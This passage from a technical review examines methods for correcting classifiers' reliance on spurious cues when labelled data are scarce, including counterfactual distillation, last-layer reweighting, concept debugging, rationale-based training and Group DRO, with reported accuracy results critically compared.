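They also used it on a problem from drug and chemical safety testing, where researchers count different types of follicle in rat ovaries. The type depends on the cells inside the follicle, but the more developed type is usually larger, so a classifier can do fairly well by size alone. A heatmap would highlight the follicle whether the classifier used its size or its inner cells. The counterfactuals were more informative because they changed the follicle's size before the correction and its inner cells afterwards.

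The method depends heavily on the quality of the counterfactuals. When Bender and colleagues replaced their preferred generator with three older ones, none improved the classifier on tissue images. A few-shot support set is also too small to train a generator, so the developer needs a pretrained one or a large collection of unlabelled images.

### What happens with different teachers

Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on the pictures of squares, where the class depended on the brightness of a small square and the background was the cue:

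- A human teacher saw each pair of images and chose whether to add the changed one.
- An oracle teacher was a second network, trained on data without the spurious correlation.
- A mask teacher was a program that checked whether most of the change lay inside the relevant region.
- A random teacher accepted or rejected each image by chance.

After one round, the human, oracle and mask teachers had all improved the classifier, the oracle most. The random teacher reduced it to chance accuracy. The improvement therefore came from the teachers' judgments, not just from the additional images.

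The result with the random teacher also shows that a careless judge can make a classifier worse. Judging the brightness of a square is easy, but people would probably make more mistakes with tissue samples. Most of Bender and colleagues' other results come from oracle teachers, but a developer who had the unbiased data needed to train an oracle could train the classifier on it instead.

With a support set of 50 images, each round produces about 50 pairs, which one expert could judge in an afternoon. For a large dataset, a person would have to judge thousands.

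The teacher's judgments also help the developer decide when to stop. Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals from validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed, instead of ordinary validation accuracy, which a cue can inflate. If the teacher agrees with 30 of 200 counterfactuals before the correction and 170 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 15 to 85 percent.

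### Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer

New examples may be unnecessary if the data already include some counterexamples and the network has learned the relevant features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often learn these features even when they rely mainly on a cue. They fine-tuned networks on waterbirds and landbirds and then tested them on ordinary pictures and on the same kind of birds against plain gray:

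| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any birds on the wrong background. Although it did badly on such birds, it recognized birds on a gray background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

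Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) replaces only the network's last layer. The developer fits the new layer by ordinary logistic regression on a set of examples with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues used held-out examples because reusing the training data gave worse results. They repeated the fit ten times with different random selections of examples and averaged the weights. They also added a penalty that sets the weights of unneeded features to zero.

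Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on the bird pictures and from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on a hair-color task. Gains on two text tasks were smaller, at 8.8 and 14.5 points. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points across the four tasks because the networks benefited less from cues that are usually right.

The method cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, which limits how many pictures it can use. The four groups in the standard bird training set have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 pictures. A balanced set would contain 4 × 56 = 224 pictures, less than 5 percent of the total. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the network doesn't become robust if it is instead shown the 56 rare pictures more often, which would avoid discarding the others.

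In a support set of 50 with groups of 24, 24, 1 and 1, the balanced selection has only four examples. The new layer would have to learn about waterbirds on land from a single picture, and any accidental detail of that picture could become another cue. If no negative review mentions *Soylent Green*, one group is empty and no balanced selection is possible. Additional cues split the examples into more groups. With two classes and three cues that are each present or absent, there are 16 groups, so even an evenly divided support set of 50 would have only about three examples in each. Delzer and Bender point out that a shortage of minority examples in the validation data also makes it hard to choose settings for a correction method.

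DFR also fails if the last layer has no useful features. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, this was a problem when a very simple cue, a handwritten digit, matched the label perfectly and the intended feature was a much more complex photograph. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

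Many developers of few-shot models already train only a small classifier on top of a pretrained model. For them, DFR means refitting this classifier on a balanced support set, which takes almost no time once they have the counterexamples.

### CBDebug turns feedback on concepts into changes to the data

DFR requires a group label for every example it uses. CBDebug, the method in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), gets similar information from a person who marks whole concepts instead of labeling individual images. It works with concept bottleneck models, which score an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predict the class from those scores.

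A person looks through the concepts and marks the irrelevant ones. Simply deleting these can backfire. In one model, deleting background concepts reduced worst-group accuracy on the bird task from 25.8 to 13.9 percent, probably because the model had few other useful concepts to fall back on. Ordinary retraining after the deletion brought in new background concepts such as "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug changes the training data first:

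1. **Label.** The model scores every training image for the marked concepts. The scores indicate, for example, how much "beach" each image contains.
2. **Reweight.** The program gives each image a weight, so that the marked concepts no longer go with the class.
3. **Augment.** The program adds marked concepts to images with low weights, for instance by pasting a patch of bamboo onto a waterbird on water. The label stays the same.

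For the second step, the program makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, which breaks the link between concept and class. It then trains a small classifier to tell shuffled examples from real ones. If η is the estimated probability that an example comes from the shuffled copy, its weight is

u = η ÷ (1 − η).

With the group sizes from the first section, the weights come to:

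| Group | Share of real data | Share of shuffled data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 49% | 25% | 0.51 |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 25% | 25 |
| Landbird on water | 1% | 25% | 25 |
| Landbird on land | 49% | 25% | 0.51 |

After weighting, all four groups count equally. But one waterbird on land counts as much as 49 waterbirds on water, which can make training unstable. The third step reduces this problem by creating more examples with unusual combinations.

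Enouen and Galhotra asked six graduate students in computer science to mark concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net represents concepts as image patches, and Post-hoc CBM represents them as words. The second task was to tell cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor surroundings as the cue. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Model and task | Original | Reweighting only | Full CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 55.6% | 51.9% |
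| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |

The largest gain, 26 percentage points, is in the first row, but the corrected model was still wrong about nearly half of its worst group. Results in that row also had a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions, so they don't show whether the third step helped or hurt. The other gains were between 5 and 8 points.

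The students often disagreed about concepts given as words. On average, two students who judged the same model agreed on 51 percent of these concepts for birds and 45 percent for cats and dogs. They agreed much more about image patches, at 98 percent for birds and 82 percent for cats and dogs. A word such as "ground" leaves more room for interpretation than a patch, which shows what the model responds to.

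The researchers then replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged the words one at a time. Worst-group accuracy on the bird task reached 58.3 percent, slightly higher than with the students' feedback. On a hair-color task, it rose from 8.7 to 51.3 percent, while average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 percent. Newer models would probably be at least as good at recognizing that "beach" isn't part of a bird.

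None of these tests was few-shot. Enouen and Galhotra give sizes for three training sets, which range from 2,738 to 162,770 images. With 50 examples, the program would have little evidence for estimating the weights, so breaking the cue would depend more on the added patches.

### Fine-tuning a model to justify its answers

A developer can also add an explanation to each training example, without changing the inputs or their weights. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to write a short justification before the answer. When asked whether "Children smiling and waving at camera" implies "There are children present", the model learned to write that the children must be present to be seen smiling and waving, and then to answer "True".

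Each training set had 1,000 examples, and the researchers selected them so that a cue matched the label perfectly. In one version, for example, every sentence pair labelled "True" was longer than a certain length and every other pair was shorter. They tested the models on 500 examples without this correlation. The following results are for the largest GPT-3 model, averaged over the cues:

| Task | Answer only, no cue in training | Answer only, cue in training | With justification, no cue in training | With justification, cue in training |
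|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? (e-SNLI) | 91.6% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Is a claim true? (CREAK) | 84.2% | 69.1% | 85.0% | 79.1% |
| Is a post offensive? (SBIC) | 79.0% | 67.9% | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Which sentence makes sense? (ComVE) | 97.0% | 91.9% | 95.6% | 91.7% |

On e-SNLI, the cue lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by about 20 points and that of the model with justifications by about 5. Ludan and colleagues report this difference as a gain of 15.4 points. Justifications raised accuracy with the cue present by only 13.0 points, because they also slightly lowered accuracy when there was no cue. On ComVE, where the model barely used the cues, justifications made almost no difference to accuracy.

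The developer doesn't need to know the cue. One of the cues was whether a text belonged to a certain cluster of embeddings, which people can't easily see. On e-SNLI, justifications raised accuracy with this cue from 70.6 to 89.2 percent. Justifications helped less when the cue was length and the task was to find offensive posts, where accuracy rose only from 50.4 to 53.4 percent, close to guessing.

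The benefit also depends on how strong the cue is. In tests with the embedding cue on e-SNLI, justifications helped only when the correlation between cue and label was above about 0.8. They also suit larger models better. Without a cue, they lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy by an average of 1.75 points and the smallest model's by 13.2 points.

Part of the improvement doesn't depend on the justification matching its example. When Ludan and colleagues gave each example a justification written for a different example with the same label, accuracy still improved by about 3 points, compared with about 10 when each example had its own justification. They suggest that having to generate any text may reduce the model's reliance on the cue.

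Few developers have 1,000 written justifications, but a model can write most of them. The researchers started with ten examples that had human-written justifications, then gave GPT-3 the correct labels for the remaining examples and had it write the justifications. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI. With human justifications, it rose by 10.0 and 13.1 points, respectively.

Justifications were less useful in prompts. The researchers took models that had already learned a cue and gave them ten e-SNLI examples that lacked the cue. Average accuracy rose from 71.4 to 79.8 percent with plain examples, but only to 74.4 percent when the examples included justifications. For a prompted model, ten such examples may therefore work better as a correction without justifications.

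Ludan and colleagues tested GPT-3 and three other families of models from 2022 or earlier, so their figures may not apply to current models, many of which already reason at length before they answer. Chua and Evans found that cues can still influence models that reason this way.

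## Does the loop help with 50 or 100 labelled examples?

In several experiments with 50 to 100 labelled examples, models became more accurate when people marked or corrected the reasons for a label. It is much less clear that explaining the model's predictions caused the improvement, because the corrected models were usually also built with more human work or more data.

### A loop for film reviews

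The loop that Lu and colleagues applied to film reviews involves two rounds of human work:

1. Annotators mark the rationales in each labelled review.
2. A program makes copies of the review and replaces 5 percent of the words outside the rationales with words that RoBERTa suggests. The copies keep the label. Lu and colleagues call them semi-factuals, because the label would be the same even if those words had been different.
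3. The developer fine-tunes the classifier on the originals and the copies.
4. An explanation method shows which phrases of up to three words the retrained classifier relies on. Annotators check these for false rationales, such as *Soylent Green*, and for missing ones.
5. The program makes new copies in which it replaces every false rationale. It also turns each sentence with a missing rationale into a training example of its own. The developer then retrains the classifier.

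In one positive review, the classifier overlooked the words "fine" and "believable" in a sentence about the actor Robert Urich, so the sentence became a new positive example.

The explanation is used only in step 4, so any gain from the first three steps comes from the annotators' marks and the extra copies.

### Results over ten runs

Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, each time starting from a different random sample of 50 reviews. For the full loop, they added 50 more reviews that the classifier was uncertain about, then generated seven corrected examples from each of the 100 reviews. They compared this with active learning, which also adds 50 such reviews but uses only their labels.

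The test sets were 488 other film reviews and four datasets from other sources. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the spread between runs. If the spreads s₁ and s₂ are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the standard error of the gain is √((s₁² + s₂²) ÷ 10).

| Test set | Active learning | Full loop | Gain in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88.64 ± 1.75 | 90.84 ± 0.99 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
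| Tweets | 78.61 ± 5.90 | 80.32 ± 4.31 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 80.50 ± 3.37 | 82.40 ± 2.14 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 92.47 ± 0.68 | 93.19 ± 1.24 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Amazon reviews | 89.80 ± 1.91 | 90.51 ± 2.17 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Only the gain on film reviews is more than twice its standard error, and it amounts to about 11 more correct answers out of 488. The other four gains could be due to chance. All five are positive, but they come from the same classifiers, so they aren't independent evidence that the loop helps.

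The classifiers also depended on more than 100 labels, because Lu and colleagues stopped training when the error stopped falling on a validation set of 245 labelled reviews.

### What the marks and the explanations added

Two controls help to separate the effect of the marks from that of a larger training set. One adds exact duplicates of the 50 reviews, and the other adds copies in which the program may replace any word, including rationales. Average accuracy in percent was:

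| Training set | Film reviews | Tweets | Film sentences | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| 50 and 350 duplicates | 86.7 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| 50 and 350 random replacements | 89.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| 50 and 350 semi-factuals | 90.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |

Duplicates made the classifier worse, so the size of the training set doesn't explain the gain. Random replacement, which needs no marks, produced about two thirds of the semi-factuals' gain on film reviews. On the other four datasets, its gain averaged 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 for semi-factuals. The marks therefore seem to matter more when the test data differ from the training data. The spreads reported for the two controls are identical on film reviews and tweets, which looks like a copying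 error, so the difference on tweets is hard to test.

The contribution of the explanations is harder to isolate. Going from 50 reviews with semi-factuals to the full loop raised accuracy by 0.7 points on film reviews and by an average of 0.4 on the other datasets, but it also doubled the number of labelled reviews. When Lu and colleagues added 50 labels to the plain classifier, its accuracy on the other datasets rose by an average of 0.9 points, so the new labels alone could account for the full loop's gain there. On film reviews, the 50 labels alone added almost nothing, so the corrections could account for more of the gain.

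Lu and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained on 100 reviews with ordinary semi-factuals, which would have settled the question. They also didn't test random corrections, the kind of control that Bender and colleagues used to show that their own gains came from the teacher's judgments.

They tested the two kinds of correction separately, with 700 new examples from each. Correcting only missing rationales gave 91.1 percent on film reviews and 79.0 percent on tweets. Correcting only false rationales, the part aimed at spurious cues, gave 89.9 percent on film reviews and 82.4 percent on tweets. On each dataset, the difference between the two corrections is about twice its standard error. We would expect this pattern if some of the false rationales were cues that help with film reviews but mislead the classifier elsewhere.

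### Five hours of marking

Annotators took an average of 184 seconds to mark the rationales in a review, or about five hours for 100 reviews. Lu and colleagues rejected roughly a tenth of the marked reviews and sent them back. They don't give a separate time for checking the explanations.

They calculate that their method is almost 28 times as efficient as having people rewrite reviews to reverse the sentiment, which takes 300 seconds per review. Most of that factor comes from comparing 100 marked reviews with 1,707 rewritten ones. Marking a review is only 1.6 times as fast as rewriting one. The classifier trained on the rewritten reviews and their originals was also better on film reviews, at 92.7 percent, although the full loop beat it on the other four datasets.

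A fairer comparison would give the same five hours to someone who only assigns labels. If each review takes one minute, which is a guess, that person could label about 300. Lu and colleagues didn't test a training set of that size. Their classifier trained on all 1,707 reviews did best on film reviews and worst on tweets, so more labels of the same kind may not help with data from elsewhere.

### Half an hour with or without explanations

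Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) did hold people's time constant in a user study, reported in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They gave 77 people 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. The classifier, a form of naive Bayes, started with ten labelled messages and initially used only ten words. Participants could label another 1,185 messages.

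In one group, 37 people could only label messages. The other 40 could also see which words had led to each prediction, and add words, remove them or change their importance. On average, people in the second group added about 34 words, removed 8, made 18 adjustments to importance and labelled 47 messages, compared with an average of 182 messages labelled in the first group.

The group with explanations ended up with better classifiers, averaging an F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the group without them. Each of their actions improved the score about twice as much. They also scored 52 percent higher on a test of how well they understood the classifier's predictions.

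The result reversed when Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages as a feature and ignoring the changes people had made to individual words. The first group's labels now gave a score of 0.94, and those from the group with explanations gave 0.87. The explanation group's 47 labels alone did slightly better with the full vocabulary than its labels and word corrections together had done with a limited one.

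But for the same number of actions, the group with explanations did at least as well with either set of words. So explanations are most useful when labels are scarce or expensive. If unlabelled examples are plentiful and each takes a few seconds to label, labelling more of them may be a better use of half an hour. We can't tell from the study whether people benefited from seeing the explanations or from being able to edit the words, because the same group had both.

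### How many corrections a model needs

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) varied the number and quality of corrections, using digit and fashion images with the same kind of telltale gray patch as in the earlier tests. The right-reasons loss needed only a few dozen marked images to overcome the patch, while CAIPI, which trains on altered copies, needed considerably more.

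The networks received only a few of these corrections, but they trained on 60,000 labelled images. A developer with a support set of 50 examples could easily mark all of them, but the model might still not learn the intended features from so few examples.

To test the quality of the marks, Friedrich and colleagues marked the whole patch, half of it, or an irrelevant area that contained neither the patch nor the object. On the fashion pictures, the uncorrected network was 58.3 percent accurate. The corrections changed this by the following number of points:

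| Method | Irrelevant area marked | Half the patch marked | Whole patch marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-reasons loss | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Altered copies | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |
| CDEP | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |

The first two methods clearly depend on what the person marks. Altered copies did poorly with incomplete marks because half of the patch remained visible in every copy. CDEP, which penalizes a different kind of attribution, still achieved two thirds of its gain when the marks were irrelevant. A developer who tested only correct marks would have credited the annotator with the whole gain.

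### Measuring reliance with the same explainer

Lu and colleagues also measured how sensitive their classifiers were to words inside and outside the rationales, because accuracy doesn't directly show whether a model has stopped using the wrong words. The share of sensitivity that fell on words outside the rationales dropped from 0.572 for the classifier trained on 50 reviews to 0.433 after the full loop.

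They measured this with the explanation method that had guided the corrections, which can make a correction look more complete than it is. For example, Friedrich and colleagues calculated how much of the gray patch on the digits the explanations highlighted before and after training with the right-reasons loss. The share fell from 23 percent to zero when measured with the gradients that the loss penalizes, but only from 60 to 32 percent when measured with LIME, an explanation method that the training didn't use.

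The risk is smaller for Lu and colleagues because their training added examples and did not directly penalize the explainer's scores. But the corrected classifier also had twice as many labelled reviews, and they give no sensitivity figure for active learning with the same 100, so the fall in sensitivity could be partly due to the extra labels.

### Rationales from another dataset

A developer can train a second model to predict rationales instead of marking them in the support set. In *Rationale-Guided Few-Shot Classification to Detect Abusive Language*, Saha, Sheth and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on HateXplain, a collection of about 19,000 posts in which annotators had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. The model gives each word in a new post a rationale score. A classifier based on BERT multiplies its internal representation of each word by this score, then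 combines the results to predict a label.

They tested the classifier on five other datasets of abusive posts, using five random support sets of each size. One comparison was with ordinary BERT. Another was with BERT after training on the most similar of the other four datasets, which gives it extra data but no rationales. Averaged over the datasets, the F1 scores in percent were:

| Posts per label | BERT | BERT trained on a similar dataset first | BERT with predicted rationales |
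|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.0 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| 100 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| 200 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.4 |
| All | 79.7 | 78.9 | 79.0 |

With 50 posts per label, predicted rationales gave an advantage of almost 5 points over ordinary BERT, but only 1.3 points over BERT with related training data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having seen other abusive posts. The advantage shrank as the number of labelled posts grew and disappeared with the full datasets.

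Saha and colleagues also gave the predicted rationales very low scores and all other words random ones. F1 fell by 3 to 13 percent, depending on the dataset, which brought the average close to ordinary BERT's. The classifier evidently used the rationales. But this control suppresses the most informative words, so it probably exaggerates the benefit of the rationales compared with treating all words equally.

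For these support sets, the researchers also chose the best version of each classifier using a validation set of roughly 1,000 to 8,600 labelled posts, a tenth of the dataset. A developer with only 100 labels couldn't do this.

### Explanations without a human judge

In Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*, the explanations change the training without any human feedback. The method works with networks that learn from many small practice tasks, each with its own support set:

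1. The network classifies an image in the usual way.
2. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives each internal feature a relevance score R, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.
3. The program multiplies each feature f by 1 + R, so a feature with a relevance of 0.5 grows by half and one with −0.5 shrinks by half.
4. The network classifies the image again from the reweighted features.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors of both predictions:

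L = ξ × L(y, p) + λ × L(y, p′),

where y is the correct label, p the first prediction and p′ the second. Suppose the network mistakes a lion for a dog. Step 3 enlarges the features that suggested "dog", so the second error is larger and training pushes harder against relying on them.

Sun and colleagues trained the networks on miniImageNet and tested them on 2,000 five-class tasks from each of four other datasets, of birds, cars, places and plants. For a network that compares regions of the support and query images, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points with five support images per class, and by 0.1 to 1.7 with one. A simpler network, RelationNet, gained only 0.3 to 0.7 points with five images per class. The confidence intervals, at most about half a point either way, cover differences between test tasks but not between training runs.

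No person judged these explanations and the training images were the same, so human labour can't explain the gains. But reweighting features also disturbs the training, and that alone can raise accuracy. In a separate experiment with one support image per class, Sun and colleagues compared their method with adding random noise to RelationNet's features. Noise raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points over the four datasets, and their method raised it by 1.0. This suggests that a little over half of the gain might have been possible without explanations.

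The networks transfer somewhat better to new kinds of pictures, but the experiments don't test for a particular spurious cue, so the improvement could have other causes. Sun and colleagues say the training helps by keeping features from becoming too specialized for the original classes.

### Tests from 2025

More recent results suggest that marked rationales can help a small training set even when the spurious cue does little harm. Tao and Shokri trained networks with and without the squares that gave away the class, and always tested them on images without squares. Average accuracy with labels only and with their two-stage method, which also uses marked regions, was:

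| Task and number of training images | Labels only, no squares | Labels only, squares | Two-stage, no squares | Two-stage, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, 10 | 59.5% | 69.7% | 73.2% | 72.6% |
| Triangles, 100 | 68.7% | 60.6% | 87.4% | 78.4% |
| Drawings of foxes and cats, 50 | 59.4% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 72.9% |
| Drawings of foxes and cats, 1,000 | 83.7% | 60.1% | 90.3% | 72.8% |
| Two species of bird, 60 | 68.4% | 69.8% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

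With 60 bird photographs, the two-stage method was 18 points better than training on labels alone, with or without squares. The squares didn't make the ordinary networks worse, so the marks mainly helped the networks learn what the birds look like. With 1,000 drawings, the ordinary networks had enough data to learn the task, and the squares lowered their accuracy by almost 24 points and that of the two-stage networks by more than 17. An improvement on a small support set therefore doesn't prove that a correction has removed the cue.

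Marking only a few images helped much less. In one test, five of the 50 triangles pointed up, and Tao and Shokri marked only those five. Accuracy on pentagons cut from the triangles rose from 57.3 to 61.8 percent, compared with 79.9 percent when they marked all 50.

Results on text are less consistent. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that rationales can improve classification of text from a different source, but the effect varies with the task and the model. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) reports that adding 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales to a training set of 87,252 cancer reports improved accuracy for some types of cancer but generally lowered overall performance. With that many reports, the classifiers had far less to gain from rationales than a model trained on 50 examples would.

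## Which corrections work when counterexamples are scarce?

When a training set has only a handful of counterexamples, generating new ones has usually corrected image classifiers better than giving more weight to the existing ones. The advantage depends on whether the generated images break the link between the cue and the label, and on how accurately someone checks their labels. With a hundred or more real counterexamples in each group, reweighting often does as well or better.

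### Eight counterexamples per group

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on nine image datasets. Eight came from four tasks: telling dark squares from bright ones (with background brightness as the spurious cue), smiling faces from unsmiling ones (watermark opacity), blond hair from other hair (gender), and tumors from healthy tissue (the hospital's color cast). Each of the eight had 800 training images and 200 validation images.

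The researchers built two versions of each task. In the symmetric version, the cue pointed to the wrong class for 2 percent of the images in each class, which left two minority groups, each with 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, only one class had such a minority group, and the other class was evenly split between the two cue values. The ninth dataset had 1,507 pictures of rat follicles. Its cue was size, and its smallest group had 93 training images.

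For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18, a small image network, from random initial weights and applied every correction to that same network. On seven of the nine datasets, the network classified all its training images correctly, including the counterexamples. It had memorized the few counterexamples without learning to ignore the cue. On new pictures of squares, the network from the symmetric version was only 1.8 percent accurate in its worst group.

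These experiments test corrections when counterexamples are scarce, but they are not few-shot in the strict sense. A training set of 800 images is several times larger than a support set, and few-shot developers usually start with a pretrained network. Counterexamples would be even scarcer in a support set. If a developer drew 50 images at random in the same proportions, with 1 percent from a given minority group, the chance of drawing none from that group would be about 60 percent (0.99^50).

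### Average and worst-group accuracy

The five corrections, all but one of them familiar from earlier sections, were:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which adjusts the last layer using equal numbers of examples from each group.
- Group DRO, which gives more weight during training to groups with high error.
- P-ClArC, which removes the cue's concept direction from the activations.
- RR-ClArC, which penalizes the network for relying on that direction.
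- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which adds generated counterexamples that a teacher has checked.

The first four had access to the true cue labels, which CFKD doesn't need. Each cell in the following table gives average group accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in percent. The last row covers all nine datasets:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
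|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
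| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of all nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two more. It was the only method that clearly helped with hair color, where no other method raised the average by more than 2.4 points.

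CFKD's lead is smaller on worst-group accuracy, where its mean is only 3 points above RR-ClArC's and it ranked first on four datasets, compared with three for RR-ClArC. A developer who cares most about the worst group therefore has less reason to prefer CFKD, especially since it took the most computing time of the five methods. P-ClArC usually needed only a minute or two of fine-tuning.

### Why reweighting did little

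On the eight smaller datasets, DFR had only 32 images to learn from, eight from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no error to correct. With the usual loss, an example changes the model's scores in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A misclassified image with p = 0.1 has 900 times as much influence as an image with p = 0.999.

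DFR achieved its best result on the follicle data, where it raised average group accuracy by 10 points. It had more images to use there, 372, and the network initially classified only 81.6 percent of them correctly.

The lack of training errors only partly explains DFR's small gains. On the symmetric smile dataset, the network was right about only one of the eight training images in its worst group, yet DFR added just 6 points to the average. On the two tissue datasets, where the network made no training errors, DFR added 8 and 6 points. Eight images are probably also too few to represent a varied group.

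Delzer and Bender also suggest that DFR did badly on the squares because it changes only the last layer, while earlier layers may separate simple features such as brightness better. Their own CFKD results count against this, because they also fine-tuned only the last layer in those runs and the same network reached 94.5 percent on the symmetric squares. The network's features were evidently good enough, and DFR mainly lacked examples.

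In this comparison, Delzer and Bender also reused training images for DFR, which was designed to use held-out ones. This let every method correct the same network with the same data, but they acknowledge that it probably made DFR less effective.

### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so a group of eight images hardly counts. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on the waterbird pictures, instead looks for the weights θ that minimize the loss of the worst group:

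minimize over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ).

In practice, the program uses all the groups at every step and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. It can also add C ÷ √n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a setting. If a majority group has 392 images and a minority group has 8, this term is seven times as large for the minority group.

A network can also reduce the loss on eight images by memorizing them. Group DRO therefore depends on a strong penalty for large weights, which makes memorizing harder.

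On the symmetric squares, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8 to 50.3 percent but sharply lowered accuracy on the two majority groups. The network had been almost perfect on those groups before the correction. Afterward, it can't have averaged more than 72.3 percent on them, because the average across all four groups was 61.3 percent and no group was below 50.3.

Developers normally use Group DRO to train a network from the start. Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already memorized their training images, so Group DRO often had as little error to learn from as DFR did. It still did better than DFR on average, perhaps because it can adjust every layer and use all the training images.

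### The dataset where CFKD failed

On the asymmetric tissue dataset, average group accuracy stayed at 75.4 percent with CFKD, while worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. DFR had the highest average group accuracy, and Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 75.6 percent.

Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause. The generated images looked like real tissue, and the changes seemed to affect either the cells or the color cast, as intended. But some changes were almost invisible, and judging whether an altered image still shows a tumor takes expert knowledge. They tried several other settings without success, and generating the images took too long for a thorough search. CFKD had worked well on the symmetric version of the same task, so success on one dataset doesn't guarantee success on a similar one.

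### Cue labels from SpRAy

The results so far assume that someone has labelled the cue in every image. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, the method that groups similar heatmaps. On four of the nine datasets, they couldn't obtain usable labels, so a developer who depended on SpRAy couldn't have used DFR, Group DRO or either ClArC method there. On the other five, mean average group accuracy was:

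| Cue labels | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 69.6% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| SpRAy labels | 65.7% | 70.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% |

The uncorrected networks averaged 63.7 percent on these datasets, and CFKD averaged 85.0 percent. Imperfect labels lowered most methods' averages by 3 to 4 points, but some individual results changed much more. On the follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, which is worse than no correction. On the asymmetric tissue dataset, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6 to 38.6 percent.

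Some results improved with the less accurate labels. On the symmetric squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, RR-ClArC's score rose from 79.6 to 86.8 percent. This 7-point gain is probably due to chance in how the researchers selected the final model, rather than to such a small change in the labels improving the correction.

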